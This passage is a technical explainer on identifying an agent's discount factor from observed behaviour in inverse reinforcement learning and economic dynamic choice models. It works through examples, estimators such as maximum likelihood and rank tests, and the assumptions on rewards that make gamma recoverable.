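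Cao and colleagues work with an infinite horizon and treat gamma as known, because they aim to recover the reward. Their theorem holds at every gamma, so it shows that one policy can fit every discount factor when the reward is unknown. It also gives the full set of rewards in one explicit formula. They show separately that the reward can be recovered, up to a constant, from the behaviour of agents with two different known discount factors.

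### More data doesn't help

Trajectories can reveal two things, the agent's policy and the environment's transition probabilities. If the agent keeps returning to every state and trying every action there, the fraction of visits to s on which it takes action a converges to pi(a|s), and the fraction of times that s' follows when it takes a in s converges to P(s'|s,a). The proof already assumes that the observer knows both exactly, as they would with unlimited data.

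Starting in the left room, the agent with gamma = 0.5 and the agent with gamma = 0.99 both switch and then stay twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, because they have the same policy. Their probabilities remain equal even for a trajectory of a million steps. An algorithm that searches for the most likely combination of reward and gamma will therefore find combinations with different gammas that fit the data equally well. If it reports a single gamma anyway, that number comes from its starting point or from a restriction its designer placed on the reward.

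### Would a preference for simple rewards help?

One could object that these rewards are contrived, since nobody trains an agent by rewarding it for the logarithm of its own action probabilities. The observer could therefore assume that the true reward is simple and ignore more complicated ones.

Assuming that the reward is simple does little to narrow down the discount factor. In the two-room example, "the right room is worth 1.54 per step" is as simple as "the right room is worth 2.77 per step", but the two imply very different horizons. Requiring the reward to depend on the current state alone rules out only gamma = 0 in that example, because an agent with that discount factor would have no reason to prefer either action.

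The same is true in any environment. A reward that depends only on the current state affects every action there equally, so the agent's choice depends only on gamma × V. Halving gamma and doubling V leaves the policy unchanged, and some state-only reward always produces the doubled V. In general, if a state-only reward r(s) with value function V(s) fits the policy at gamma, then r(s) + (gamma/gamma' - 1)V(s) fits it at any other positive discount factor gamma'.

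That formula also shows how assuming a simple reward could help identify gamma. Suppose the true reward is 1 at a single goal and 0 everywhere else, in an environment with thousands of states. The substitute reward at another discount factor adds a multiple of V in every state, so it generally gives a different amount at each distance from the goal. An observer who expects rewards to be zero almost everywhere would prefer the original and could get a good estimate of gamma. But many agents, like OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, also get rewards along the way, and an observer who assumed they were rewarded only at the final goal could misjudge their horizons.

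It isn't clear that log pi counts as a complicated reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) calls it "particularly simple", and mathematically it is, because anyone who can write down the policy can get this reward by taking its logarithm. If a policy is easiest to describe as a set of habits, a preference for short descriptions might well favour this reward, and therefore an agent that ignores the future. For an agent that plays a complicated game well, "it wants to win" is probably a much shorter description than a list of habits. Even then, the preference may not distinguish a gamma of 0.99 from one of 0.999.

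Bayesian statistics gives a more precise version of the reply. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over gammas and rewards, and updates it on the observed policy:

odds of gamma1 against gamma2 after seeing pi = odds before × p(pi|gamma1)/p(pi|gamma2)

Here p(pi|gamma) is the probability that an agent with discount factor gamma has the policy pi, averaged over all the rewards it might have. This average depends on the prior over rewards, so that prior can determine the estimate of gamma even if the observer initially favors no value of gamma.

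In the two-room example, suppose two observers see the same policy. Both think gamma is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.99, know that alpha is 1, and expect the difference in reward between the rooms to follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The first observer assumes a standard deviation of 1 and correctly concludes that 0.99 is about nine times as likely as 0.5. The second assumes a standard deviation of 10 and correctly concludes that 0.5 is about twice as likely as 0.99. An agent with gamma = 0.5 would need a reward difference of 2.77 to follow this policy, which the first observer considers unlikely. The second expects larger differences, which would usually give an agent a much stronger preference than 80 to 20, especially if the agent is patient.

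Unlike in most estimation problems, enough data doesn't make observers with different priors agree here, because once they know the policy exactly, further trajectories don't change the odds of different discount factors. A prior over rewards is still useful if evidence supports it. For example, the observer may know what rewards the developer used in training, although the agent may have come to value something else. The resulting estimate of gamma is only as reliable as that evidence.

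Economists have had a version of this argument. James Heckman and Salvador Navarro complained that if models like these are identified only through the researcher's assumptions, their results seem "at the whim of investigator choice". Rust (2010), commenting on a paper by the economist Michael Keane, replied that all empirical work in economics depends on strong prior assumptions, and that a model should be judged by whether it fits the data and predicts new data better than its competitors. Judging models this way seems right as a general standard.

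The agent's behavior in the original environment can't identify its discount factor, because every gamma fits that behavior equally well. Predicting how the agent will behave in a changed environment, such as the one with the jammed door, is a better test.

### How estimators handle the discount factor

Economists who treat the discount factor as known usually set it to a value like 0.95, according to Abbring and Daljord. Hao and colleagues report that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, but that studies that estimate it often find lower values. The usual choices may therefore make people and firms look more patient than they are.

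Recent machine learning work by Van der Laan and colleagues also treats gamma as known, because identifying it would take additional assumptions or sources of information. They set the temperature to 1 and develop estimators with valid confidence intervals for quantities such as how much better one policy is than another by the agent's own standards. Their method uses log pi in place of the true reward. This works for comparing policies because, at a fixed gamma in the same environment, every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between two policies.

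The difference still depends on which gamma the researcher picks. In the two-room example, an agent that starts on the left does better by moving to the right room and staying there than by never leaving the left room. The difference in value is 1.386/(1 - gamma), which is 2.8 at gamma = 0.5 and 139 at gamma = 0.99. A confidence interval computed at either gamma accounts for sampling error in the estimated policy and transition probabilities, but not for uncertainty about gamma, which here changes the difference by a factor of 50.

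Hao and colleagues estimate the discount factor instead, which requires an added assumption. They studied which crops farmers in Story County, Iowa, planted between 2012 and 2023. For one group, which planted corn after corn about 40 percent of the time, they assumed that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. Under this assumption, the discount factor is between 0.681 and 0.848, an effective horizon of roughly three to seven years. The assumption is plausible, and the range is narrow enough to be useful. Without any assumption about payoffs, the same planting decisions would be consistent with every discount factor from 0 up to 1.

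## Assumptions about rewards that make the discount factor recoverable

A single assumption about payoffs was enough to give a useful range for the Iowa farmers' discount factor. Economists have worked out several assumptions like this. They apply to trained agents too because, as Rawat and Rust show, both fields use the same formula for choice probabilities. For a soft-optimal agent choosing between actions a and b in state s, it implies that

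alpha log[pi(a|s)/pi(b|s)] = [r(s,a) - r(s,b)] + gamma × (E[V(s')|s,a] - E[V(s')|s,b])

The left side is the log odds of a against b, which an observer can measure. The right side is the difference in immediate reward plus gamma times the difference in future value. From one state alone, the observer can't separate these two terms. But if the immediate term is the same in two situations, any difference in the log odds between them must come from the future term.

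Alpha is set to 1 below. This only means measuring rewards and values in units of alpha, and gamma has no units, so the estimate doesn't change. (An observer who assumed a specific nonzero amount of reward would still need to know alpha.)

### Two situations with the same immediate reward

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some feature of the state affects what happens later but not the present reward. Suppose an agent starts each episode in a lobby. It can stop, which ends the episode, or enter a room with a chest. In the room it can open the chest or leave, and either action ends the episode. Lights in the lobby and the room are green if the chest holds a large prize and red if it holds a small one.

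The observer doesn't know how much the agent values the prizes or how large the penalty for entering is. The observer assumes only that entering has the same immediate reward under both colours, and that stopping and leaving are worth 0.

| Light | Enters from the lobby | Leaves without opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 71.4% | 11.9% |
| Red | 40.7% | 50.0% |

The agent's choices in the room show how much it values being there. For a soft-optimal agent, log pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s). Leaving has a Q-value of 0, so V is minus the logarithm of the probability of leaving. That gives 2.127 under green and 0.693 under red, a difference of 1.434. The log odds of entering are 0.914 under green and -0.376 under red, a difference of 1.290. The cost of entering is part of both log odds, so it cancels:

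1.290 = gamma × 1.434

Gamma is therefore 0.90. If the agent ignored the future, the light wouldn't affect whether it enters.

A longer delay makes the test more sensitive to long horizons. If the room is 100 steps from the lobby, the difference in log odds is gamma^100 × 1.434. This is 0.52 for a gamma of 0.99 and 1.30 for 0.999, so the observer can easily tell the two discount factors apart.

Economists look for situations like this outside the laboratory. Abbring and Daljord describe a gasoline loyalty programme in which customers bought more often as they got closer to a reward. If a customer's points don't change what a tank of gasoline is worth to them today, the increase in purchases is evidence about how heavily they discount the reward.

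### Why one restriction can leave several discount factors

The chest example is unusually easy because stopping and leaving both end the episode. In most problems, the episode continues whatever the agent does, and the value of the next state depends on gamma.

Abbring and Daljord handle this by choosing a reference action b and setting its reward to zero in every state. Then V(s) = -log pi(b|s) + gamma E[V(s')|s,b]. Writing m for the list of numbers -log pi(b|s), one per state, the solution is V = (I - gamma P_b)^-1 m. Now suppose that action a has the same immediate reward in states s1 and s2. Subtracting the log odds of a against b in s2 from those in s1 gives

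difference in log odds = gamma × [P_a(s1) - P_b(s1) - P_a(s2) + P_b(s2)] (I - gamma P_b)^-1 m

where P_a(s1) is the row of transition probabilities for action a in state s1. Gamma is the only unknown, but the right side is a curve in gamma and can pass through the observed number more than once.

In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, the difference in log odds is 0.040, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both solve the equation. The difference in future value is about 0.118 at 0.34 and about 0.042 at 0.95, and multiplying either difference by its discount factor gives 0.040. So the agent might be discounting a large future difference heavily, with an effective horizon of 1.5 steps, or a small one lightly, with an effective horizon of 20 steps.

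Abbring and Daljord prove that the solutions are isolated and that only finitely many lie below any bound less than 1. Their proof requires either that the log odds differ between the two situations or that the difference in future value is nonzero for an agent with gamma near 0. Hao and colleagues show that an environment with N states allows at most N - 1 solutions.

The environment can further reduce the number of solutions. If taking b for k steps in a row erases all effects of the agent's earlier choice between a and b, in both s1 and s2, there are at most k solutions. If b resets the environment to a fixed starting state, k is 1 and the discount factor is unique. The standard example in economics is replacing a bus engine, which resets the mileage since the last replacement to zero.

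A second exclusion restriction can also help. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 satisfy one restriction and 0.07 and 0.90 satisfy the other, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But sampling error can remove this overlap. When they imitated it by changing the choice probabilities by less than one percentage point, the solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. They recommend keeping every discount factor that nearly satisfies both restrictions, which in this example are those from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91.

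Sometimes no discount factor fits, which shows that at least one assumption is false. In the three-state example, changing one choice probability from 0.49 to 0.48 removes both solutions.

### The action with zero reward

Setting one action's reward to zero in every state still leaves every gamma possible, but it lets an exclusion restriction narrow them down.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same device. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that each state has an "anchor action" whose reward the observer knows. The choice of anchor and its reward can be arbitrary if the aim is only to find some reward that reproduces the agent's policy, but a wrong choice can greatly affect an estimate of gamma.

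In the chest example, suppose that leaving the room under a green light actually reduces the agent's reward by 0.5, and that the large prize is worth 0.5 less than before. The agent still leaves 11.9 percent of the time, so the observer calculates the same difference of 1.434 between the rooms. The true difference is 0.934, so the difference in log odds in the lobby is 0.840. The observer divides 0.840 by 1.434 and estimates gamma as 0.59, when its true value is 0.90, and cannot detect the error from the data.

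Abbring and Daljord show that the reference reward can be any constant, not just zero, and that the observer doesn't need to know its value. They also show that the observer can correct for a reference reward that varies between states in a known way. If it varies in an unknown way, the estimate goes wrong.

### Assumptions about the shape of the reward

Hao and colleagues avoid the zero-reward action by making assumptions about how rewards vary from state to state. Their method is easiest to see from the formula for all the rewards that fit a policy:

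r(s,a) = log pi(a|s) + V(s) - gamma E[V(s')|s,a]

For a fixed gamma, every reward is a linear function of the N unknown values V(s). Many plausible assumptions about rewards are linear too:

| Property | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | r(w+1) ≥ r(w) | An extra coin never lowers the reward |
| Concavity | r(w+1) - r(w) ≥ r(w+2) - r(w+1) | Each extra coin adds no more than the one before |
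| Homogeneity of degree one | r(2w) = 2r(w) | Twice as many coins give twice the reward |
| Zero cross-difference | r(w+1,z) - r(w,z) is the same for every z | A coin adds the same reward whether the battery is full or low |

If the observer has N independent equalities that determine the values, one more equality gives a polynomial equation in gamma of degree at most N. Inequalities give polynomial inequalities, which rule out ranges of gamma or some of the equation's solutions.

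Consider three rooms in a row, containing one, two and three coins. At each step the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring room. Its reward depends only on the room it is in, and each extra coin adds the same unknown amount k. The observer sees this policy:

| Room | Moves left | Stays | Moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | - | 12.9% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| 3 | 29.7% | 70.3% | - |

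In room 1, the log odds of moving right are 1.907. Both actions give the same reward there, so these log odds equal gamma × (V2 - V1). In room 3, the log odds of staying are 0.861, which equals gamma × (V3 - V2).

Room 2 is worth more than room 1 because it has an extra coin and because it gives access to room 3. The second advantage is log(0.129/0.042), or 1.118, since staying in room 1 and moving left from room 2 both lead to room 1. In the same way, room 3 gives slightly worse access than room 2, by log(0.673/0.703), or -0.043. So

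1.907/gamma = k + 1.118

0.861/gamma = k - 0.043

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes k and leaves 1.046/gamma = 1.161, so gamma is 0.90. The observer didn't need to know what a coin is worth or to assume that any action has zero reward.

Weaker assumptions give a range for gamma. If each extra coin adds no more reward than the one before, gamma is at most 0.90. If the third coin also adds at least half as much as the second, gamma is at least 0.15. Assuming only that reward is monotonic in the number of coins does not rule out any value of gamma in this example.

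Hao and colleagues test their approach on a model of a firm that enters and leaves a market, with a true discount factor of 0.95. They assume that the researcher knows the firm's operating profit but not its fixed costs, its entry costs or what it gets for its assets when it leaves. If none of these unknown amounts varies with the conditions that determine operating profit, every polynomial has its root at 0.95, even though the restrictions don't determine the unknown amounts. In a second entry model, which does set the reward for inactivity to zero, inequalities alone put the discount factor between 0.939 and 0.972, or an effective horizon of 16 to 36 steps. Both calculations use exact choice probabilities, so an estimate from real trajectories would be less precise.

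### Behaviour that changes as an end approaches

Changes in behaviour over time can also help recover gamma. If an action's immediate reward is the same at every step, changes in the agent's behaviour as the episode runs out are evidence about gamma, because the agent has fewer future steps to consider. At the last step, its choices depend only on immediate rewards. Abbring and Daljord show that, if one action has zero reward, comparing the last two steps can give a single value for gamma.

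Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, identify the discount factor without needing to observe the last step or set any reward to zero. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities stay constant over the observed dates, but do not restrict the value of anything afterwards.

Their simplest example is a machine that is either in good condition or worn. At each date, a firm either repairs it or keeps it running. The firm could equally be a reinforcement learning agent that sees a countdown. The derivation uses these quantities:

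- p_t(s) is the probability of repair at date t in condition s, and L_t(s) is the log odds of repair.
- z_t(s) = L_t(s) - L_(t+1)(s) is the change in log odds between consecutive dates.
- v_t is the value of having a worn machine minus the value of having a good one.
- d is the effect of repair on the probability that the machine is worn at the next date.
- rho is how much more likely a worn machine is than a good one to be worn at the next date, if the agent doesn't repair it.
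- h_t is -log(1 - p_t) for a worn machine minus the same quantity for a good one.

The log odds of repair are the difference in immediate reward plus gamma d v_(t+1). The immediate part is the same at every date, so subtracting one date from the next removes it:

z1 = gamma d (v2 - v3)

z2 = gamma d (v3 - v4)

With only two observed dates, the observer has z1 and no way to separate gamma from v2 - v3. A third date supplies z2 and a link between the two changes in value. Because log pi = Q - V, the value of a state is the Q-value of not repairing minus log(1 - p_t). Taking the difference between a worn and a good machine gives

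v_t = constant + h_t + gamma rho v_(t+1)

The constant is the difference in immediate reward between running a worn machine and running a good one. Subtracting date 3 from date 2 removes it:

v2 - v3 = (h2 - h3) + gamma rho (v3 - v4)

Multiplying both sides by gamma d turns the left side into z1. On the right, gamma d (v3 - v4) is z2, so

z1 = gamma [d(h2 - h3) + rho z2]

All the unknown values have gone. Liu and Lin generate these repair probabilities from a model with a gamma of 0.80:

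| Machine | At date 1 | At date 2 | At date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2515 | 0.2719 | 0.3363 |
| Worn | 0.5767 | 0.6023 | 0.6726 |

Without repair, a good machine is worn at the next date with probability 0.25 and a worn one with probability 0.75, so rho is 0.50. Repair lowers both probabilities by 0.20, so d is -0.20. For a good machine, z1 is -0.10570 and z2 is -0.30508, and h2 - h3 is -0.10205. The bracket is therefore

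(-0.20)(-0.10205) + (0.50)(-0.30508) = -0.13213

and gamma = -0.10570/-0.13213 = 0.80. The log odds for a worn machine give the same answer.

The calculation is very sensitive to errors. If the observer measured the first probability for a good machine as 0.2615 instead of 0.2515, the estimate from that condition would fall from 0.80 to 0.40. Getting the standard error down to even one percentage point takes about 1,900 observations of a good machine at date 1.

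### How much data the harder cases need

With more than two states, a choice between two actions may depend on only one combination of the differences in value, such as their sum. If the differences fade at different rates, today's sum doesn't determine tomorrow's, and the observer needs more dates to eliminate the unknown values. Liu and Lin construct three four-state models that need three, four and five dates, and in each model every gamma between 0 and 1 fits if the observer has one date fewer.

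They then simulate seven dates of choices with a true gamma of 0.80. The table shows the root mean squared error of their estimator in the model that needs five dates, when the observer knows the transition probabilities. The two columns use different final payoffs, which make the choices more or less informative about gamma.

| Simulated sequences | Error, less informative choices | Error, more informative choices |
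|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.501 | 0.282 |
| 100,000 | 0.364 | 0.136 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.152 | 0.060 |

In the less informative case, the estimate from 100,000 sequences has a larger error than always guessing 0.5, which would give an error of 0.30. Maximum likelihood has a smaller error in small samples, 0.286 at 10,000 sequences, but the same error of 0.152 at a million. Even with a million sequences, the typical 95 percent confidence set from Liu and Lin's method has a length of 0.74.

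The dates near the end of the observed period strongly affect the estimator's accuracy. In the model that needs three dates, with a million sequences, the error was 0.305 when the estimator dropped some of the equations for those dates and 0.055 when it used them all.

Economists usually can't collect samples this large, but a developer can often run a simulated environment a million times, or avoid sampling error altogether by reading the action probabilities from the agent's network. But if the network's own probability is one percentage point away from soft-optimal behaviour, the estimate is still off by as much as if the observer had mismeasured the probability by one point.

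### Agents that behave the same at every step

The method can't recover the discount factor if the agent's policy doesn't change over time. Every z_t and every change in h_t is then zero, so the equation becomes 0 = gamma × 0, which is true for every discount factor.

This is a serious limit for trained agents. An agent whose network receives only the current state, with no countdown and no memory, can't change its policy as the end approaches. An agent with a countdown may not have learned to use it. And if the task has no end, even an optimal agent has no reason to act differently in the same state at different times.

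When the policy does change, the change may be visible only near the end. In the repair example, the change in log odds shrinks to about 35 percent of its size with each step further back. Ten steps before date 2, it would be below 0.00001, too small to measure from trajectories. The change extends further back if the agent is more patient or its actions have more lasting effects.

Cao and colleagues use the same source of information to recover rewards instead of gamma. They take gamma and the final reward as known, and show when a policy that changes over time determines a reward function that does not, up to an added constant. The agent has to be able to reach every state, and its possible action sequences have to lead to sufficiently varied distributions over states.

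### What an experimenter can enforce

All of these methods depend on what the agent has come to value. The environment's designer controls the transitions, the agent's observations and the training reward, but not what the agent values.

| Method | What the experimenter can build in | What has to be true of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Light and chest | The light predicts the prize but doesn't affect the training reward for entering | It doesn't value the light itself, and stopping and leaving are worth the same to it under either colour |
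| Coins in rooms | Training reward rises by the same amount with each coin | It values each extra coin equally |
| Countdown | Training rewards and transitions don't change over time | It values the same outcome equally at every step, and its behaviour responds to the countdown |

Small violations of these assumptions can change the estimate considerably. If the agent with gamma = 0.90 gets an extra internal reward of 0.1 for entering under a green light, the observer's estimate rises to 0.97 and the implied horizon rises from 10 steps to 33. If the third coin is worth 5 percent less to the agent than the second, the estimate from the three rooms rises to 0.94, which implies a horizon of 17 steps.

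Larger violations are sometimes easier to notice. If the third coin is worth only half as much as the second, the same calculation gives a gamma of 1.41, which is impossible. But Abbring and Daljord point out that a false restriction may still give a gamma between 0 and 1, and then we can't tell from the data that it is false.

A better experiment can remove some of these errors. If the agent has learned some environments where green means the large prize and others where red does, averaging the two differences in log odds cancels any fixed preference for one colour. But training seems more likely to produce a preference for whichever colour currently means the large prize, and averaging doesn't cancel that.

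Varying the distance to the chest helps with that. As the distance grows, the prize's discounted value shrinks, while an internal reward for entering under the better light stays the same, as long as it doesn't depend on the distance. With distances of one and two steps, the agent in the example could have a gamma of either 0.9 or 0.1, because gamma - gamma^2 is 0.09 for both. Adding a distance of three steps rules out 0.1.

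## Algorithms that fit rewards and discount factors together

A few researchers have extended inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the discount factor, gamma, along with the reward. Their algorithms always return a value for gamma, even when the behaviour can't determine one. In that case, the value depends on what the algorithm maximizes and on any other constraints.

### Maximum likelihood

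The inputs are a set of trajectories, the transition probabilities and a list of features for each state, such as whether it contains a coin. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the unknowns are the weights and gamma. A simple version works like this:

1. Pick trial values for the weights and gamma.
2. Calculate the soft-optimal policy for them.
3. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities that this policy gives to the observed actions.
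4. Change the weights and gamma slightly in the direction that raises this score, and repeat until it stops rising.

Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, follow the same outline but score whole trajectories instead of single actions. In their model,

p(trajectory) is proportional to exp(r(s0) + gamma r(s1) + gamma^2 r(s2) + ...)

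This differs from the soft-optimal policy because rewards shrink by a factor of gamma at each step while the temperature stays the same, so the agent's choices become more random as the trajectory goes on. Suppose two actions differ only in their immediate reward, and the agent favours the better one by 4 to 1 at the start. With gamma = 0.9, the odds fall to about 1.2 to 1 after 20 steps. The fitted gamma therefore depends partly on whether the agent's choices become more random over time, which is unrelated to how it values later rewards.

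In a grid of 25 cells, where moves succeed 70 percent of the time, the reported estimates were generally within 0.02 of the true gamma when few cells had rewards and within 0.03 when many did. With a true gamma of 0.8, the estimate was 0.79 from 150 trajectories and 0.80 from 240. In a 121-state environment with coloured objects, estimates from 200 trajectories were within 0.02 of the true gamma. The largest true gamma in the printed examples is 0.95, where estimates within 0.02 would imply horizons from 14 to 33 steps.

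Giwa and Lee also use a five-state example to argue that assuming the wrong gamma is harmful. An agent with gamma = 0.35 heads for a reward of 1 instead of a reward of 10. An existing algorithm that assumed gamma = 0.9 learned a reward under which a different first action was best. The algorithm is at fault, though, because some other reward reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly at 0.9.

### Where the search ends up

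The small errors are surprising because, if every gamma can fit the same policy when paired with some reward, the likelihood should have no single peak.

Suppose the observer of the two-room agent assumes that the left room gives a reward of 0 per step and the right room gives an unknown reward R. Both rooms offer the same options, so their values differ by R, and the log odds of choosing the right room are gamma × R. The likelihood therefore depends only on that product. If the agent chooses the right room 80 percent of the time, every pair of gamma and R with gamma × R = 1.386 maximizes the likelihood.

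A gradient search stops when it reaches any of these pairs. If it takes small steps, with the same learning rate for both unknowns, its starting point determines the answer:

| Starting gamma | Starting R | Final gamma | Final R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.46 | 3.03 |

Both searches start from the same gamma and fit the data perfectly, but one implies a horizon of nearly 90 steps and the other under 2.

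Giwa and Lee acknowledge that different parameter values can give the same likelihood, and suggest learning sparse rewards to avoid this. Their features may also have ruled out some of these values, and the growing noise in their model may have added information that a fixed policy doesn't contain. They report only some of their runs, so it's hard to know whether the sparse rewards, the features or the noise mattered.

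They also state that the log-likelihood is concave when no reward is negative. A concave function has no local peaks lower than its maximum, so a gradient search would always reach the best score. But the two-room example is a counterexample, even for trajectories of a single move, where their likelihood is the same function of gamma × R. The average of two best points of a concave function must also be a best point, but averaging the best points (0.5, 2.77) and (0.99, 1.40) gives about (0.745, 2.09), whose product is 1.55 and which fits worse.

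A search for the discount factor can go wrong even when the rewards are known. At the fork from Samiei and colleagues, one branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the other is worth 50 gamma - 50 gamma^2, which is highest at gamma = 0.5. If the agent always takes the immediate 10, a search that starts at gamma = 0.4 moves down towards 0, and one that starts at 0.6 moves up towards 1.

Running the search from many starting points helps reveal both problems. It's probably even better to fix gamma at several values in turn, find the best weights for each, and plot the resulting likelihoods. If the plot is flat, the data don't determine gamma, even if a single run converges on one value.

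### An application to monkeys

In the master's thesis *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng (2023) corrects this method's gradient. When rewards are discounted, a visit to a state at step 3 counts for more than a visit at step 10, so Zheng calculates the gradient with an algorithm indexed by time step. Zheng also tests the concavity claim numerically and finds that the function is neither concave nor convex.

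Zheng then applies the corrected method to field experiments with wild vervet monkeys, which foraged either alone or in competition with another monkey. The reward combines the type of food and the distance the monkey has to travel. In the fitted model, monkeys foraging alone are farsighted and value only their preferred food. In competition, the monkeys value immediate rewards in much the same way, but their discount factors differ with social rank.

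Competition could make rank appear to affect patience even if it doesn't, because a rival may take the food first. If a rival has a 20 percent chance of taking the food at each step, its expected value is multiplied by 0.8 per step, just as it would be with discounting. A monkey with a gamma of 0.95 would appear to have a gamma of 0.76 if the observer ignored the rival. Zheng models the rival's behaviour, using either observed action frequencies or an assumption about how many steps ahead each monkey reasons about the other. Errors in that part of the model would still affect the estimated discount factor.

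### Several agents with the same reward

Observing several agents that want the same thing but discount it differently is a more principled way to narrow down the answer. When the observer knows the discount factors of two such agents, as in the result of Cao and colleagues, each policy gives its own expression for the shared reward, and the two have to agree for every state and action:

alpha log pi1(a|s) + v1(s) - gamma1 E[v1(s')] = alpha log pi2(a|s) + v2(s) - gamma2 E[v2(s')]

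N states and M actions give NM equations in 2N unknowns. If the transitions vary enough between actions, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

Yao and colleagues drop the assumption that the observer knows the discount factors, but assume that the reward depends only on the state. For K agents and a trial set of K discount factors, the observer writes down KNM linear equations. The (K + 1)N unknowns are the N shared rewards and each agent's N values. In matrix form the equations are Phi x = b, where x lists the unknowns and b contains the logarithms of the action probabilities.

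The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. If adding b to Phi as an extra column raises the rank, the equations contradict each other and no reward fits at those discount factors. If the rank stays at (K + 1)N - 1, exactly one reward fits, up to a constant.

It's easier to see when this works by recalling that, at a trial value g, the substitute reward r + (gamma/g - 1)V fits a single agent's behaviour as well as its true reward r and discount factor gamma do. Two agents with the same r have to agree on this substitute, so

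(gamma1/g1 - 1)V1 = (gamma2/g2 - 1)V2 + constant

The true discount factors make both brackets zero. Any other pair works only if V1 and V2 have the same shape, meaning that one is a multiple of the other plus a constant. (This assumes that the agents' choices allow only one reward at each trial value, up to a constant. Yao and colleagues count rewards on arrival in a state, which changes the formula slightly but not the conclusion.)

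In the two-room environment, V has only two entries, so all agents' values have the same shape. Each agent's trajectories reveal only its own product gamma × R, so the observer can learn the ratios between the discount factors but not the discount factors themselves, however many agents there are.

Three rooms are enough to fix this. Take the environment with one, two and three coins, where an agent with gamma = 0.9 earlier revealed its discount factor because the observer assumed that each coin was worth the same. Now drop that assumption and add an agent with the same rewards and gamma = 0.5. Both agents must imply the same increase in reward from room 1 to room 2, and from room 2 to room 3:

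1.9065/g1 - 1.1183 = 0.8648/g2 - 0.7295

0.8611/g1 + 0.0432 = 0.4229/g2 + 0.1542

The only solution is g1 = 0.90 and g2 = 0.50, which makes both sides of each equation equal 1, the value of a coin.

The estimate is fragile because the two agents' values have nearly the same shape. The second agent moves right from room 1 70.4 percent of the time. If the observer measured 71.4 percent instead, the solution would change to about 0.26 and 0.13. Estimates should be more reliable for agents whose discount factors lead to very different plans.

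A developer could create such a group by training several copies of an agent with the same reward and different nominal discount factors. The copies would have to end up valuing the same things, which training doesn't guarantee. Observing a single agent in two environments avoids that problem, and Cao and colleagues show that sufficiently different environments also reveal the reward when gamma is known. If the reward depends only on the state, the environments can reveal gamma too, as the jammed door does in the two-room example. But the agent tries that door 75.2 percent of the time if gamma is 0.9 and 76.8 percent if it is 0.99, and distinguishing the two values would take around 3,000 tries.

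### What a grid search can miss

Yao and colleagues tested their rank condition on three small environments, each with three soft-optimal agents:

- In the toy environment, the agent chooses between going almost directly to a final reward and first trying to collect a smaller reward on the way.
- In the big-small environment, a reward of 2 and a reward of 20 lie at different corners of a grid.
- In the cliff environment, the agent risks a fall on its way to a large reward.

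They tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In all three environments, a shared reward existed only for the true combination.

With two agents in the toy environment, every pair of distinct discount factors on the grid had a reward that fit. Many of these rewards led to poor behaviour in other environments. Yao and colleagues used each reward to plan in 100 randomly altered versions of the toy environment and measured how much of the achievable value was lost under the true reward. For about 40 percent of the rewards, the average loss was more than half.

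A grid search can miss solutions, so the three-agent result doesn't prove that three agents are enough. Suppose three agents in the two-room environment have discount factors of 0.31, 0.53 and 0.97. Any combination in the same ratio fits equally well, such as 0.155, 0.265 and 0.485 with twice the reward. But a grid with steps of 0.01 contains no other combination in that ratio, so the search would find only the true one.

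Something similar probably happens in the toy environment. The agents' actions have different effects only in the starting state, which offers three actions, so each agent's policy provides two independent numbers. The three agents together provide six numbers to determine seven unknowns, which are the three discount factors and the rewards of four states, in a task that effectively ends at the final reward. There should therefore be a continuous family of solutions between the grid points. The other two environments are more convincing because the agents there make informative choices in many states.

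### Linear programming and maximum entropy

The rank test needs exact action probabilities and a computationally intensive search, so Yao and colleagues also propose two algorithms that look for one good solution. Each has an inner step that finds a reward for fixed discount factors, and an outer step that searches over the discount factors using Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new trial based on the results so far. In the toy environment, Bayesian optimization needed at most 100 trials, compared with about a million for the grid search.

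The linear-programming algorithm is for agents that always take an optimal action. It builds on Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 method, which looks for a reward that makes the observed action better than the next-best one by the widest possible margin. Maximizing the sum of several agents' margins doesn't work. In the toy environment, it gave the three agents discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, although the last two behave differently from each other. Yao and colleagues therefore first find the states and actions where a reward can make the observed action strictly better, then maximize the smallest margin among them.

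The maximum-entropy algorithm is for soft-optimal agents. For a given set of discount factors, it searches for the most random policies that visit each state as often as the agents do, with later visits weighted less. If no shared reward produces such policies, it penalizes the set. Otherwise, it scores the set by the policies' total discounted randomness.

| Environment | Ranges that fit the optimal agents | Learned by linear programming | True values for the soft-optimal agents | Learned by maximum entropy |
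|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0 to 0.43, 0.43 to 0.87, 0.87 to 1 | 0, 0.35, 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| Big-small | 0 to 0.20, 0.20 to 0.68, 0.87 to 1 | 0.38, 0.74, 1 | 0 or 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0.06 to 0.28, 0.28 to 0.52, 0.52 to 0.95 | 0.04, 0.44, 0.84 | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

(The ranges assume the true reward. The paper gives two different values for the first soft-optimal agent in the big-small environment.)

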